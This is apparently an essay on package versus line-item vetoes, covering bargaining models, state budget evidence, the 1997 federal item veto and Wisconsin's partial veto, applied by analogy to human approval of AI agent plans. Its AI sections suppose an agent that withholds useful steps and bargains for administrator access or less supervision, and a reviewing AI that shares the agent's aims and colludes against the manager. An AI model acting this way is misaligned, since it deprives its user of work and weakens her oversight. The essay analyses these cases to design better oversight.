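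Both parties would gain over time by agreeing always to pass the universal project and the two good ones. A party that controls both branches is tempted to break the agreement, and it resists only if it cares enough about what it would lose later. Let δ be the weight it puts on the next period's payoff relative to this one, and W the average payoff per period once cooperation has ended. The agreement holds if

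δ ≥ (1 + b − B) / (B + b + u − W).

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from cheating. A lower W makes cheating less attractive because it leaves the parties with a worse fallback. With B = 0.7, b = 0.2, u = 0.2 and one party in full control half of the time, cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.53 under an item veto, but 0.67 under a package veto or an alternating one. The item veto helps to sustain cooperation because it gives worse results when the parties don't cooperate. Fox and Polborn use this result to explain why item vetoes seem to have had little effect on state spending.

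### Whether trades do more good than harm

The model has only two parties, and both take part in any deal, so no outsiders can lose from it. Most of the argument about logrolling concerns outsiders.

The case for bundling issues is that a vote on one issue takes no account of how strongly people feel. Suppose each of three voters has a favourite project that is worth 5 to her and −2 to each of the others. If they vote on the projects separately, each one fails by two votes to one. If they pass all three, each voter gains 5 − 2 − 2 = 1. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock relied on this kind of reasoning in 1962 when they put logrolling at the centre of their account of majority rule. In a laboratory experiment on bargaining over several issues, *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2021) also found that the ability to make offers on combinations of issues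 was critical for reaching agreement.

Riker and Brams (1973) showed in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* that trades can leave everyone worse off. In their example, three voters face six proposals. Each voter values four of them at 2 or 3 each and the other two at −4 each. Every proposal has two supporters and one opponent, so without trades all six would pass and each voter would get a total of 2.

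But any two voters can do better by making a deal. Voter 2 agrees to help defeat a proposal that she values at 2 and voter 3 values at −4. In return, voter 3 helps defeat one that she values at 2 and voter 2 values at −4. Voters 2 and 3 each gain 2, while voter 1, who liked both proposals, loses 6. Voter 1 then makes a similar deal with voter 2, and later another with voter 3.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
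|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After voters 2 and 3 trade | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After voters 1 and 2 trade | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After voters 1 and 3 trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the end, all six proposals have failed. Each voter has gained 2 from each of her own two trades and lost 6 from the one she was not part of. Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably good for society but that systematic trading can hurt everyone. *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (Uslaner and Davis, 1975) extended the paradox to decisions that require unanimity.

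Half a century later, Casella and Macé (2020) review the theory in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* and conclude that trading votes improves on ordinary majority voting only under strong assumptions. If groups of any size can make deals, some sequence of trades always leads to a stable result in which no voter can be made better off without making another worse off. But voters may not find that sequence, even with greater foresight. In the model with the most farsighted voters, a stable result may not exist.

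A proposer who designs the bundles can do more damage than voters who trade among themselves. In another example in the review, from Câmara and Eguia, each of three projects is worth 3 to one voter and −2 to each of the others. Passing all three would leave every voter with −1, so they would reject a single bill containing everything. The proposer instead splits each project in half and writes three bills, each combining halves of two projects. Two voters gain 0.5 from each bill and pass it, while the third loses 2. All three projects become law, and every voter ends up with −1.

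Even hostage-taking can benefit voters. *Legislative hostage-taking* describes a model with elections in which a minority party blocks a policy both parties support unless a divisive one passes too. The threat is credible only when the divisive policy benefits the voter, so hostage-taking makes the voter better off when it happens. This result is much more favourable than Fox and Polborn's, but it applies to a different situation, in which the voter herself gains from the policy the minority party demands.

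### What the two sides reveal to each other

The parties in Fox and Polborn's model know each other's payoffs. When parties don't know each other's payoffs, bundling also affects what they can learn. *Informational Loss in Bundled Bargaining* (Chen and Eraslan, 2012) studies a committee chair who proposes a policy and a division of money to legislators whose views on the policy she does not know. If she knew their views, bundling the two issues would always help her, because she could use the money to buy support for the policy.

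When the chair doesn't know whether a legislator will accept a policy change, tying it to money risks losing both. In one example with a single legislator, she is considering a policy change that he would probably reject. If he votes on the issues separately, she can propose it and keep the money either way, and her expected payoff is 0.09. If a single vote decides both, she drops the policy change to protect the money, and her payoff is zero.

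People can also become less honest when they expect to be paid. Before the chair makes her offer, the legislators can tell her how close their views are to hers. A legislator who expects her to pay for his support has a reason to exaggerate his opposition, and the chair then learns nothing from him. Chen and Eraslan show that legislators can communicate informatively in a wider range of cases when the chair keeps the issues separate, and argue that the loss of information can outweigh what she gains from bundling.

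*Credible Comparisons in Multi-Issue Bargaining* reaches the opposite conclusion about a different kind of information. When two sides bargain over several issues together, one side can credibly tell the other which issue matters more to it, because asking for more on one means accepting less on another. That side would have a strong incentive to lie if each issue were settled separately. A single bill with no item veto can therefore help the legislature, and often the executive too.

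The two results are compatible because they depend on which information is secret. In a companion model, Chen and Eraslan find that bundling always helps the chair when she knows where the legislators stand but not how much they care. Bundling helps people communicate their priorities, but it can discourage them from admitting how little they object.

### When the proposer is an AI

Applying the model to an AI agent is an inference, and the result depends on whose payoffs count. Fox and Polborn weight both parties' payoffs equally in their average, but if an agent has no interests that matter morally, only the approver's payoffs count.

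Counting only the human overseer's gains strengthens the case for item-by-item approval but does not settle it. When B is 0.7 and b is 0.2, she does better with an item veto from u = 0.3 upwards, whereas the average of the two sides' gains favours it only from u = 1.1. Below 0.3, she still does better with a package veto. When u is 0.2, for example, she gets 0.6 under a package veto and 0.2 under an item veto.

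In the database example, the universal project is the move to the cloud. Suppose the manager wants a detailed record of every change, which would slow the agent down. The agent wants to keep administrator access, which would make its later tasks easier but create a small security risk for her. If she must approve the whole plan, the agent might offer both. If she can approve the items separately, she will refuse the access, so an agent that cares only about its own aims will leave out the record too, and she will lose it without ever seeing it proposed.

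That loss assumes the agent has its own aims, predicts her answer and withholds useful work when it gets nothing in return. If the agent instead proposes everything useful, whether or not she grants it anything, she loses nothing by having the item veto. She gets the universal project and both projects that benefit her, worth u + 0.9 in total.

An agent that knew exactly what the manager wanted would propose only those three items, and she could safely approve the whole plan. The item veto helps when a well-meaning agent is wrong about what she wants. As an extreme case, suppose it proposes all five projects. The table shows her payoff from each kind of agent.

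| How the agent chooses what to propose | Whole plan, u = 1.2 | Item by item, u = 1.2 | Whole plan, u = 0.2 | Item by item, u = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues its own aims and predicts her answer | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Proposes exactly what benefits her | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Proposes all five projects | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Whole-plan approval is better in only one of these comparisons, where the agent is selfish and the task is not valuable enough to use as a hostage. Useful trades are therefore a weak reason to prefer whole-plan approval. They matter only with an agent that bargains with its user, and fixing that behavior would be more urgent than changing the approval rule. If the agent wants more access or less supervision, granting it may also weaken the manager's position in every later negotiation, which a fixed loss of 0.3 does not include.

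Because the manager can rewrite the plan, she can ask for the detailed record if she thinks of it. A selfish agent can then withhold only options she doesn't know about or effort she can't check. Either may still be valuable, especially when she has hired the agent for expertise she doesn't have.

With a selfish agent, an alternating veto would give her 1.6 or 0.6, at least as much as either ordinary veto. But it would do so by letting the agent cancel parts of the plan she had approved, in retaliation for those she had refused. With a helpful agent, she would gain nothing from the rule. The objection that the two sides are not equals is also stronger here than for a legislature.

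Items that benefit the manager may harm other people, and neither rule makes her consider that harm. Her "bad" project is worth 0.2 to her and reduces the other side's payoff by 0.8. If the harm falls only on an agent whose interests don't matter, she loses nothing by approving the project. But if it falls on her staff or customers, they are in the same position as the voter left out of a trade in Riker and Brams's example.

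When a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the manager, the manager's interests may be ignored. If the reviewer shares the agent's aims, the situation resembles a government in which one party controls both the legislature and the executive. Neither the package veto nor the line-item veto then protects the manager, because the reviewer has no reason to reject the items that harm her.

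## What happened where executives could strike single items

President Ronald Reagan told Congress in 1987 that an item veto would let him "carve out the boondoggles and pork". Pork is spending on local projects that benefit one district at everyone's expense. Most research on the item veto has tested Reagan's claim by examining whether governments spend less when the executive can strike single items. Researchers have usually found that they spend about the same, which is hard to reconcile with models in which the veto shifts a great deal of power.

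### State budgets

Abrams and Dougan (1986) compared American states in a single year and found that those with an item veto spent less. One year of data can't show whether the veto held spending down or whether thrifty states were more likely to have one, as Holtz-Eakin (1988) pointed out in *The Line Item Veto and Public Sector Budgets*. That study used data on 48 states from 1966 to 1983.

He first averaged each state's figures over the whole period and compared the states, allowing for differences in income, population, grants received, assets and debts. Current spending, which covers running costs, was about 1 percent lower in states with an item veto, far too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Capital spending, on things like roads and buildings, was about 22 percent higher in those states, and this was the only statistically significant difference. He concluded that the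 item veto does not affect budgets in the long run.

The data support a weaker conclusion, because only seven states lacked an item veto throughout the period and the margin of error for its effect on current spending runs from a cut of about 12 percent to an increase of about 11 percent. The comparison could easily have missed a cut of 5 percent, which would have mattered to supporters of the item veto such as Reagan.

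Holtz-Eakin then followed each state over time, which controls for lasting differences between thrifty and lavish states. Almost no state gained or lost the veto in these years, so he couldn't measure the effect of adopting it. Instead, he tested whether changes in party control affected budgets differently in states with and without the veto.

They did, most clearly when the opposing party controlled the legislature but the governor's party had enough seats to prevent an override. The table gives his estimates of the veto's effect in that situation, in 1972 dollars per resident.

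| | Democratic governor | Republican governor |
|---|---|---|
| Current spending | −22.11 | −0.60 |
| Capital spending | +0.75 | −10.68 |
| Grants to local governments | +13.16 | +5.13 |
| Total spending | −8.20 | −6.15 |
| Tax revenue | +7.49 | +15.59 |
| Other revenue | −11.38 | −5.39 |
| Deficit | −4.31 | −16.35 |

A cut of $22 per resident is roughly a tenth of the approximately $227 that a typical state spent on current costs. But grants to local governments rose, and total spending fell by less than 2 percent. Under Republican governors, higher revenue reduced the deficit more than lower spending did.

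When a governor faced a hostile legislature and could not prevent an override, the line-item veto was associated with a deficit $11.08 higher under Democrats and $11.66 lower under Republicans. For other governors, it was associated with a slightly higher deficit.

These estimates are less precise than their decimal places make them look. Holtz-Eakin calculated them from all his results, including those that were not statistically significant. The comparison group is also small. Only 30 of the 864 state-years in his sample (a state-year is one state in one year) had a governor without an item veto facing a legislature controlled by the other party.

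Thirty years later, *Politics, partisanship and the power to veto* (2018) used detailed budget data and accounted for party control and the risk of an override. It found that the item veto had "very weak influence, if any" on governors' ability to shape state budgets. The short-run effects Holtz-Eakin found may therefore be real but limited to his period, or they may come from his small comparison group.

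States also did not adopt the line-item veto at random. *Budget institutions and political insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2003) studied adoptions from 1865 to 1994 and found that fiscal conservatives were the most likely to propose it. A simple comparison of states with and without the veto would therefore make it look more effective than it is if the conservatives' states were already thrifty, or less effective if they proposed it because they expected big spenders to take over.

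The line-item veto may have a clearer effect on how much budgets change. Between 1978 and 2007, state spending varied less from year to year where governors could strike or reduce items than where they could only accept or reject a whole bill. This fits the theory, because an approver who can refuse each change separately will keep more of the status quo. The evidence is stronger for individual categories of spending than for total spending, where the result depends on the statistical method.

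### What governors strike

Governors may have little interest in using the item veto to save money. Abney and Lauth (1985) surveyed state budget officers and concluded that governors used it mainly for partisan purposes. Gosling (1986) reached a similar conclusion after studying Wisconsin governors' vetoes, many of which concerned policy rather than spending. Holtz-Eakin cites both studies as evidence that a federal item veto would mostly help presidents pursue their own agendas.

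Budget bills often contain instructions on what an agency must or must not do with its funds, and some vetoes remove only those instructions, leaving the money in place. *Gubernatorial Use of the Item Veto for Narrative Deletion* notes that governors in Georgia and Wisconsin have often struck out such instructions. The agency may then spend the same amount on something else, so a study of budget totals would show no effect.

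Some governors have even used the item veto explicitly to keep taxes and spending higher. Douglas (2018), in *Maintaining Higher Taxes and Spending More With the Line-Item Veto*, examined five governors in four states and found several such cases. He describes them as uncommon but sometimes decisive for the state's budget. In a statistical study, they would partly cancel out those in which other governors cut spending.

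### The president's item veto, 1997–98

The Line Item Veto Act took effect in January 1997. Davis and Rafferty (1998) reviewed its use for the Congressional Budget Office in *The Line Item Veto Act After One Year*. They point out that the act did not create a true veto, because the president had to sign a whole bill into law before he could cancel items in it. He then had five days to cancel them.

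The president could cancel sums in the annual spending bills, new spending on programmes such as entitlements, and tax breaks with very few beneficiaries. He had to cancel a sum entirely or leave it alone. Congress could reverse a cancellation by passing another law, but he could veto that law, so a reversal would normally need two thirds of both chambers. A "lockbox" rule lowered the legal limits on spending by the amount saved, which stopped Congress from using the money elsewhere.

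President Bill Clinton cancelled 82 items in 11 laws in 1997. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the cancellations would save $355 million in 1998 and just under $1 billion over five years. The government was then spending about $1.7 trillion a year.

Nearly half of the cancellations (38) were military construction projects. They removed 3.1 percent of the money in that year's military construction bill, while no other annual spending bill lost more than 0.09 percent. Members of Congress complained that Clinton had relied on outdated information, and he admitted this was true of some projects. Congress restored all 38 over his veto in February 1998.

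Another cancellation failed because of a dispute over what counted as an item. Congress had given federal employees a new chance to switch pension schemes, which would have reduced their contributions to one of the government's pension funds. Clinton treated the lost contributions as spending so that he could cancel the provision, and claimed this would save $854 million over five years. The CBO put the saving at about $100 million, and a federal court ruled that he had no authority to cancel the provision. After these reversals, the act saved a total of less than $600 million over five years.

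Davis and Rafferty suggest that the savings were small partly because of the circumstances of 1997. Clinton and Congress had just agreed on a plan to balance the budget after more than two years of negotiation, which may have settled disputes that would otherwise have led to cancellations. But the lockbox, a permanent part of the act, may also have discouraged Clinton from cancelling large sums, since he could not redirect the savings to programmes he preferred. When Congress considered a similar power in 2006, the CBO still expected it to have only a limited effect on spending, according to Government Executive's *Line-item veto power found to have minimal effect on spending* (2006).

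The Supreme Court struck down the federal line-item veto in June 1998, ruling six to three in *Clinton v. City of New York*. The case concerned two cancellations. One had removed a tax break for people who sold food-processing companies to farmers' cooperatives. The other had revived a federal claim against New York State over Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The state estimated that as much as $2.6 billion was at stake, whereas the CBO counted this cancellation as a saving of $200 million. An item can therefore matter much more to the people it affects than an estimate of federal spending suggests.

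In the opinion on FindLaw, the majority held that the act violated the constitutional procedure for making laws. Both chambers must pass a bill and present it to the president, but a cancellation left a law whose text neither chamber had voted on. The court gave no opinion on whether the item veto was good policy. Its reasoning still bears on the trades that an item veto can undo, since a member of Congress might have voted for the original bill only because of the cancelled provision.

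### Latin American presidents

Research on Latin America has paid more attention to how presidents use partial vetoes in bargaining. In *Item Vetoes and Attempts to Override Them in Multiparty Legislatures*, Palanza and Sin examined Argentina from 1983 to 2007 and found that Congress was more likely to override vetoes of whole bills than partial vetoes. They argue that a total veto hurts everyone who supported the bill, so they share a reason to override it. With a partial veto, the president can split that coalition by deleting some articles while keeping enough benefits for other legislators. An approver who can strike items can therefore create a different package by choosing which parts to keep.

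*Line-item vetoes as a coordination mechanism* (2024) studied Brazilian laws and decrees from 1988 to 2010. It associates total vetoes with conflict between the president and Congress, but argues that presidents used partial vetoes to coordinate with the parties in their own coalition. *Veto Bargaining and the Legislative Process in Multiparty Presidential Systems* found that whether Argentina's president had a majority in Congress did not explain how likely a veto was.

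Chilean presidents almost never vetoed a whole bill. Belmar Soto and Navia (2023), in *Partial Presidential Vetoes and Executive–Legislative Bargaining*, counted 2,346 bills that reached the veto stage between 1990 and 2018. Presidents partially vetoed 97 and rejected only one outright. They were more likely to use a veto when they had stronger support in at least one chamber, which suggests that they often used it to make final edits with their allies.

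### Why the measured effects are small

One common explanation, that legislatures leave out whatever they expect the executive to strike, doesn't by itself account for why budgets look so similar. Leaving out expensive projects would shrink the budget, and comparisons between states would show the difference. The total would stay the same only if legislators replaced those projects with others that the governor likes.

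Legislators also include many items that they could expect to lose, although the basic agenda-setter model predicts no vetoes. Indridason cites Reese (1997), who counted item vetoes in ten states from 1973 to 1992. The average was 425 per state, or about 21 a year, and the numbers ranged from zero to 1,350.

Congress does not seem to have held back much in 1997 either. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favoured the veto, counted 423 projects in the 1998 energy and water bill that Clinton had not requested, and he cancelled eight of them. Members may have guessed correctly that he would spare most of the projects, or they may have needed more than a year to adjust to the veto.

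Holtz-Eakin notes that a legislature can also respond by combining spending the governor wants with spending she opposes in a single line, so that she must accept or reject both. Davis and Rafferty report that state legislatures have used such devices for years, though they found no sign that Congress did so in 1997. Holtz-Eakin suggested testing for this tactic by checking whether budgets contain fewer lines when the governor's veto is more effective. If they do, the item veto may have little effect because legislatures have partly turned it back into a package veto.

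Limits on what a bill may contain could also make the effects of the two vetoes more similar. Most state constitutions restrict a bill to a single subject, which gives a governor with only a package veto some protection from bundling. These limits probably don't fully explain the similarity, because budget bills, the main target of item vetoes, still combine a great many programmes. They also don't explain the small savings in 1997, since Congress has no general single-subject rule.

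Fox and Polborn attribute the item veto's weak effects to its tendency to sustain cooperation over time. In a single round of their model, the item veto reduces spending because no partisan project survives. But when parties cooperate over time, they pass good projects for both sides, which brings spending back up.

Their earlier example shows how this could hide the veto's effect. The universal project is worth 0.2 to each party, and one party controls both branches half of the time. Suppose also that every project costs the same, and that δ, the weight each party puts on its payoff in the next period, is 0.6. This δ is high enough to sustain cooperation under an item veto but not under a package veto.

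| | Item veto, with cooperation | Package veto, without cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Projects passed under divided government | Universal and both good projects | Universal and both good projects |
| Projects passed when one party holds both branches | Universal and both good projects | Universal and that party's good and bad projects |
| Average number of projects | 3 | 3 |
| Average payoff per party | 0.6 | 0.35 |

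Spending is the same under the two rules, but the parties do much better with the item veto. If the universal project were worth 0.5 and δ were 0.55, spending would be higher under the item veto, averaging 3 projects instead of 2.5.

This explanation works only if the parties care enough about the future to cooperate under an item veto. If they do, which party holds which office should make little difference to the budget. Holtz-Eakin's short-run results count against cooperation, because the veto's apparent effect depended heavily on party control. The weak effects in the 2018 study fit cooperation more easily, but they would also make sense if the item veto didn't matter much. A better test would look at which projects pass when one party controls both branches, where the two columns of the table differ.

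### Projects that legislators expect to lose

The item veto can also increase pork-barrel spending. Senator Lawton Chiles of Florida explained in 1983 how members of Congress could add popular projects and leave the president to strike them: "The President will take the heat. We will get the credit." Indridason included this motive in his model.

In the model, a bill sets the level of a public good, such as defence, and can fund one local project for each legislator. A project that costs α is worth α to the legislator whose district receives it and costs every legislator εα. A legislator also earns credit with voters, worth βα, if the legislature passes a bill that includes her project, even if the executive then strikes it.

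In one example, the first of seven legislators has a project that costs 4, the next five have projects that cost 5 each, and the seventh has one that costs 15. The example sets ε to 1/15 and β to 1/16. A change in the public good is worth 1 to each legislator, but the executive prefers the current level. Legislator 2 writes the bill, and five votes can override a veto.

Under a package veto, legislator 2 proposes the change in the public good together with her own project. The project costs each legislator 5/15, or 0.33, which is less than the 1 they gain from the change. So all seven would vote to override a veto, and the bill becomes law with one local project in it.

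With an item veto, the executive could strike that project and keep the change in the public good. The other legislators would gladly let him, because each would save 0.33. So legislator 2 protects herself by including everyone's project, at a total cost of 44. The executive then strikes the change in the public good and the projects of legislators 4 to 7, leaving three projects that cost 14.

Legislators 1, 2 and 3 prefer this version to the original bill. Each loses the change, worth 1 to them, but saves (44 − 14)/15 = 2 on other people's projects. An override would need five votes, and only four legislators want one.

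All seven foresee this outcome when they first vote on the bill. Legislators 4, 5 and 6 oppose it because they would each pay 14/15, or 0.93, towards the surviving projects and earn only 5/16, or 0.31, in credit. Legislator 7 would earn 15/16, or 0.94, for a project that she knows the executive will strike. Her vote passes the bill four to three. Spending on local projects is 14, nearly triple the 5 spent under the package veto, and nobody gets the change in the public good that all seven wanted.

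In the example, the bill would fail if legislator 7's project cost only 14 instead of 15, because her credit would no longer cover her share of the costs. Indridason acknowledges that a package veto does better only under conditions that seem somewhat restrictive. In his model, if legislators have no motive to claim credit, at most one local project survives an item veto, and pork never exceeds what a package veto would allow.

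The override rule is just as important. If the legislature had to vote separately on each item the executive struck, no pork would survive, because only one member would benefit from restoring each local project. But legislators could then add as many projects as they liked without penalty and leave the executive to refuse them all.

Some evidence supports the model. Abney and Lauth found more emphasis on pork in states where the governor had an item veto, and Reese's counts show that many legislatures regularly pass items that governors strike. However, Indridason knew of no systematic study of whether voters reward legislators for projects that never get built.

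### What the executive wants

In the model in McCarty's *Presidential Pork* (2000), a stronger veto reduces spending on local projects, but by less if the president prefers spending in some districts over others. A president who needs votes in Florida, for instance, might strike projects in other states and protect those in Florida. Arguments for the item veto often assume instead that an executive who represents the whole country will not want pork.

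Clinton's stated reasons in 1997 suggest that his own priorities mattered a great deal. Davis and Rafferty found that his most common reason for cancelling an item was that he had not requested it in his budget. They also warned that Congress might respond to the veto by adding projects the president wanted, which could increase total special-interest spending. He would then have gained power without saving money.

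### From budgets to AI agents

A governor who uses her veto to get a $10 million clinic instead of a $10 million road has won a better bargain, but total spending hasn't changed. Studies of total spending therefore can't refute the bargaining models. Brown's simulation measured how much closer policy came to what the governor wanted, which researchers can't determine from a budget.

Someone evaluating oversight of AI agents could make a similar mistake by judging it by the number of refusals. If a manager approves every step, the agent may have learned to leave out steps she dislikes, or she may have stopped reading the requests. It would be better to compare what the agent did with what she would have chosen if she had understood every option.

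Developers can also run an experiment that was impossible with state governments. They could give the same agent the same tasks, randomly assign either whole-plan or item-by-item approval, and tell it which rule applies. Comparing its proposals under the two rules, before anyone reviewed them, would show how much the agent changed them in anticipation of the rule. Independent reviewers could then judge how much each step was worth to the user.

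Until such experiments exist, the state record is only a loose guide to what item-by-item approval would do. Unlike a legislature, which can often override a governor, an agent normally has no right to override its user. The closest match is therefore a governor facing a hostile legislature that can't override her vetoes, which describes only 14 percent of Holtz-Eakin's sample. Repeated dealings may also matter less for an agent that doesn't remember earlier tasks and has no stake in later ones. Both differences suggest that item-by-item approval could change an agent's behavior more than the item veto seems to have changed state budgets.

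Whether agents would act like Indridason's legislators depends on how developers train them. Because voters may reward the attempt, legislators add projects they expect the executive to veto. An agent would have a similar incentive only if its training rewarded it for proposing steps that people refuse, perhaps because a longer plan looks more thorough.

An approver needs a lot of information to judge items one at a time. Clinton cancelled 38 military projects, some of them because his facts were out of date, and Congress could restore those projects. If a manager refuses a necessary step for the same reason, the AI agent can't overrule her, so it needs a way to tell her what she has missed.

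## When the parts of a plan depend on one another

Refusing one step of a plan can change what the other steps do. An approver who strikes individual steps may therefore cause unintended damage, even when the agent is honest and each of her decisions looks sensible on its own.

### Eight ways to approve three steps

In three steps of the plan to move the customer database, the agent will copy the records to the cloud, redirect the website to the new database and delete the old one. No backup exists in this example. The manager can allow or refuse each step, which gives eight possible combinations.

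| Steps carried out | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The old system keeps running |
| Copy | The old system keeps running, with a spare copy in the cloud |
| Copy, redirect | The website uses the new database, and the old one remains as a fallback |
| Copy, redirect, delete | The move is complete |
| Redirect | The website points to an empty database |
| Copy, delete | The records survive in the cloud, but the website looks for them on the old server and fails |
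| Delete | The records are gone |
| Redirect, delete | The records are gone, and the website points to an empty database |

Only the first four combinations are consistent with the order in which the steps depend on one another. The worst two come from refusing the copy but allowing the deletion.

A manager who had this table in front of her would never choose those two. If she knows what every combination is worth, the right to strike items from a given plan can't hurt her, because she can always keep the whole plan. But people who answer prompts one at a time don't choose between combinations. She might have told the agent last week that it could run deletion commands without asking, and now refuse the copy because she is worried about sending customer data abroad. An agent that worked mechanically through its list would then skip the copy and delete the only records. A capable agent would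 probably notice the problem and stop, but she would then be relying on the judgement that her approval was supposed to check.

To prevent this, an approval should take effect only if it covers a valid set of steps, meaning one that includes every step its members need. Formally, if P(i) is the set of steps that step i needs, a set of approved steps S is valid when P(i) is a subset of S for every i in S. When the manager refuses the copy, the software should also withdraw her permission for the redirection and the deletion. It could instead add the copy back to the plan, but then it would be carrying out a step she had refused.

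The rule removes most combinations but few that the manager would want. In the full seven-step plan, suppose that creating the new database, copying the records, checking them and redirecting the website must happen in that order. Deleting the old database requires those four steps and the backup, while closing the unused accounts is independent of every other step. Of the 128 possible combinations, 22 are valid, including the one she preferred in the original example, which keeps the old database and carries out the other six steps.

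A prerequisite can still fail after the manager approves it. If the connection fails halfway through the copy, the deletion would do as much harm as if she had refused the copy. A careful agent can prevent this by making the deletion step compare the two databases first and stop if they differ. That check prevents the harm whether the copy failed or the manager refused it.

Some steps also need a later step. Suppose the agent takes the website offline during the move and the manager refuses the step that brings it back. Every step she approved has its prerequisites, but the website stays offline. The two steps should count as one item. Someone has to identify these connections, and the agent usually knows the most about them, but a dishonest agent could exaggerate them to turn its plan back into a package.

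### Acceptable steps that add up to a bad result

The opposite problem arises when steps are harmless separately but harmful together. Suppose an agent asks to put customer addresses in a shared folder so that the sales staff can use them. A month later, it asks to open the folder to an outside contractor who needs product photographs. Granting either request alone is worth 1 to the manager, but granting both exposes the addresses, a loss of 10 for her.

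In principle, she can avoid this by judging each step in the light of everything she has already approved. Let Sₖ be the first k steps, with S₀ the reversion point. The value of the finished plan is then the sum of the changes along the way:

v(Sₙ) = [v(S₁) − v(S₀)] + [v(S₂) − v(S₁)] + … + [v(Sₙ) − v(Sₙ₋₁)]

If she approves only steps that improve on the current situation, every term is positive, and so is the total. She would refuse the contractor's access because it takes the value from 1 to −10. But she has to remember the addresses and see the connection, which is harder if a colleague approved the first request. A plan that lists both steps makes the connection easier to notice, though a plan with only seven steps has 21 pairs to compare.

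If she judges each step by its immediate effect, she will also refuse good plans whose first step makes her worse off. For example, if the provider charges more for storage than a spare copy is worth, copying the records leaves her slightly worse off until the website starts to use them. She needs to see the later steps to know why copying the records is worthwhile.

If she approves a first step that leaves her worse off on its own, her reversion point moves. Suppose the agent begins the move by taking the website offline, and she will be 5 worse off if it stays offline. Halfway through, the agent discovers that the provider charges much more than it had thought, so completing the move will leave her 2 worse off than if she had never begun. She would have rejected the plan at the start had she known this, but now she will approve the remaining steps because losing 2 is better than losing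 5.

She has lost most of the protection of a veto, even though the agent hasn't deceived her. She would keep more of it if the agent could restore the old website at a cost of 1, since she would then prefer to stop. Item-by-item approval therefore works better when the agent saves the steps that are hard to undo for last.

### How Wisconsin governors wrote laws by deleting words

Before the 400-year extension of school funding, another Wisconsin governor had also made a new rule by deleting text. In 1975 Governor Patrick Lucey struck the word "not" from the phrase "not less than 50 percent", which turned a minimum into a maximum.

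Wisconsin voters gave their governor the partial veto in 1930. A memorandum from the Wisconsin Legislature (2025) suggests that voters were responding to the legislature's large combined bills. The state constitution lets the governor approve an appropriation bill "in whole or in part". According to the State Democracy Research Initiative at the University of Wisconsin's law school, no other state has read such a provision as broadly.

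The state's supreme court has applied the same main test since 1935. Karofsky (2025) explains in *Lemieux v. Evers* that the words that remain must form a "complete, entire, and workable law". They must also be relevant to the original bill. The court does not ask whether legislators would have voted for the result.

A concurring opinion in the same case describes two vetoes from the 1970s that passed the test. In one, the governor made optional local referendums on tax increases compulsory. In the other, the legislature had allowed taxpayers to give a dollar of their own money to a public campaign fund, and the governor's deletions let them commit a dollar of the state's money instead.

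Governors later deleted single letters to form new words. In 1987 Governor Tommy Thompson changed a 48-hour limit on detaining young offenders to "ten days" by keeping only the letters he needed from the surrounding text. Voters banned this in 1990, but governors could still combine whole words from different sentences.

Governor Jim Doyle did so in 2005. The legislature's budget would have moved $268 million from the state's transportation fund to a fund for Medical Assistance, its health programme for people on low incomes. According to Doyle's veto message, in the records of the Wisconsin Legislature, he deleted this transfer and used parts of four other provisions to move $427 million to the general fund, partly to pay for schools. The four provisions concerned borrowing for a motorway interchange, passenger rail, street improvements in one village and a pedestrian crossing.

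Doyle's new sentence had 20 words. Ballotpedia (2025) reports that he chose them from 752, while other accounts say 272. The larger number seems more likely, given how many provisions he used. Voters banned combining parts of different sentences into a new one in 2008, with 70.6 percent in favour.

The 400-year veto of 2023 followed a disagreement about how long school districts should be able to keep raising more money. Governor Tony Evers had proposed letting them raise an extra $350 per pupil in the first year and $650 in the second, with later increases tied to inflation. The legislature allowed $325 in each of the two years and no further increases. Evers's deletions extended the $325 annual increase to 2425, which restored long-term growth, but as a fixed amount instead of one tied to inflation.

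Two taxpayers sued, arguing that 402 years could not be "part" of two years and that the ban on creating new words from letters should also cover creating new numbers from digits. The court rejected both arguments in April 2025, four to three. Karofsky wrote that the constitution does not limit a partial veto by how much it changes policy. Justice Brian Hagedorn wrote in dissent that the power to reject a law had become a power to make one without a vote in either chamber.

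The bargaining models in the earlier sections help to explain why this power is so strong. The governor can make any workable law out of the legislature's words, instead of only choosing which of its items to keep. This makes him the proposer, and his version stands unless a supermajority in both chambers overrides it. In 2023 the state senate voted to override Evers, but the assembly did not hold a vote.

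Karofsky wrote in the opinion that the legislature could respond by changing the school-funding rule in a later budget, proposing a constitutional amendment, or keeping policies out of appropriation bills, since the partial veto applies only to those bills. A second case that year made the last option more useful. McCarthy (2025), in *Developments in the Governor's Partial Veto Authority*, describes a bill that set up accounts for literacy programmes but put $0 in them. The court ruled unanimously that this was not an appropriation bill, so Evers had no power to veto parts of it.

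Legislators can therefore protect a programme's wording from the governor's cuts by putting its funding in a separate bill. But this separates two items that depend on each other, so the programme can become law without the money it needs.

The legislature also pursued an amendment, which it had to pass in two successive terms before voters could decide. According to Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin voters to decide on a constitutional amendment* (2026), the second vote was 18 to 15 in the senate and 54 to 41 in the assembly. Redman (2026), in *Wisconsin voters pass two of three constitutional amendments*, reports that the amendment won 51 percent of the vote that November. It bars governors from using a partial veto to create or increase a tax or fee, or to authorise anyone else to do so.

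The amendment still leaves room for other kinds of rewriting. Redman gives the example of Governor Scott Walker, a Republican, who turned a one-year moratorium on certain school referendums into one lasting 1,000 years. The new wording does not appear to prevent such an edit, because it does not raise a tax. In 2025 some legislators circulated a more thorough reform that would have let governors veto only entire sections or reduce amounts of money. That would have defined how large an item had to be, whereas the amendments of 1990, 2008 and 2026 each banned one way of misusing the veto on smaller pieces.

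Someone who can only delete words can thus still give a text a new meaning, and the same is true of computer commands. Suppose an agent proposes to delete all staff accounts that nobody has used for a year. If the manager strikes the condition about the year, perhaps because she thinks it is a needless detail, the command deletes every staff account, including those still in use.

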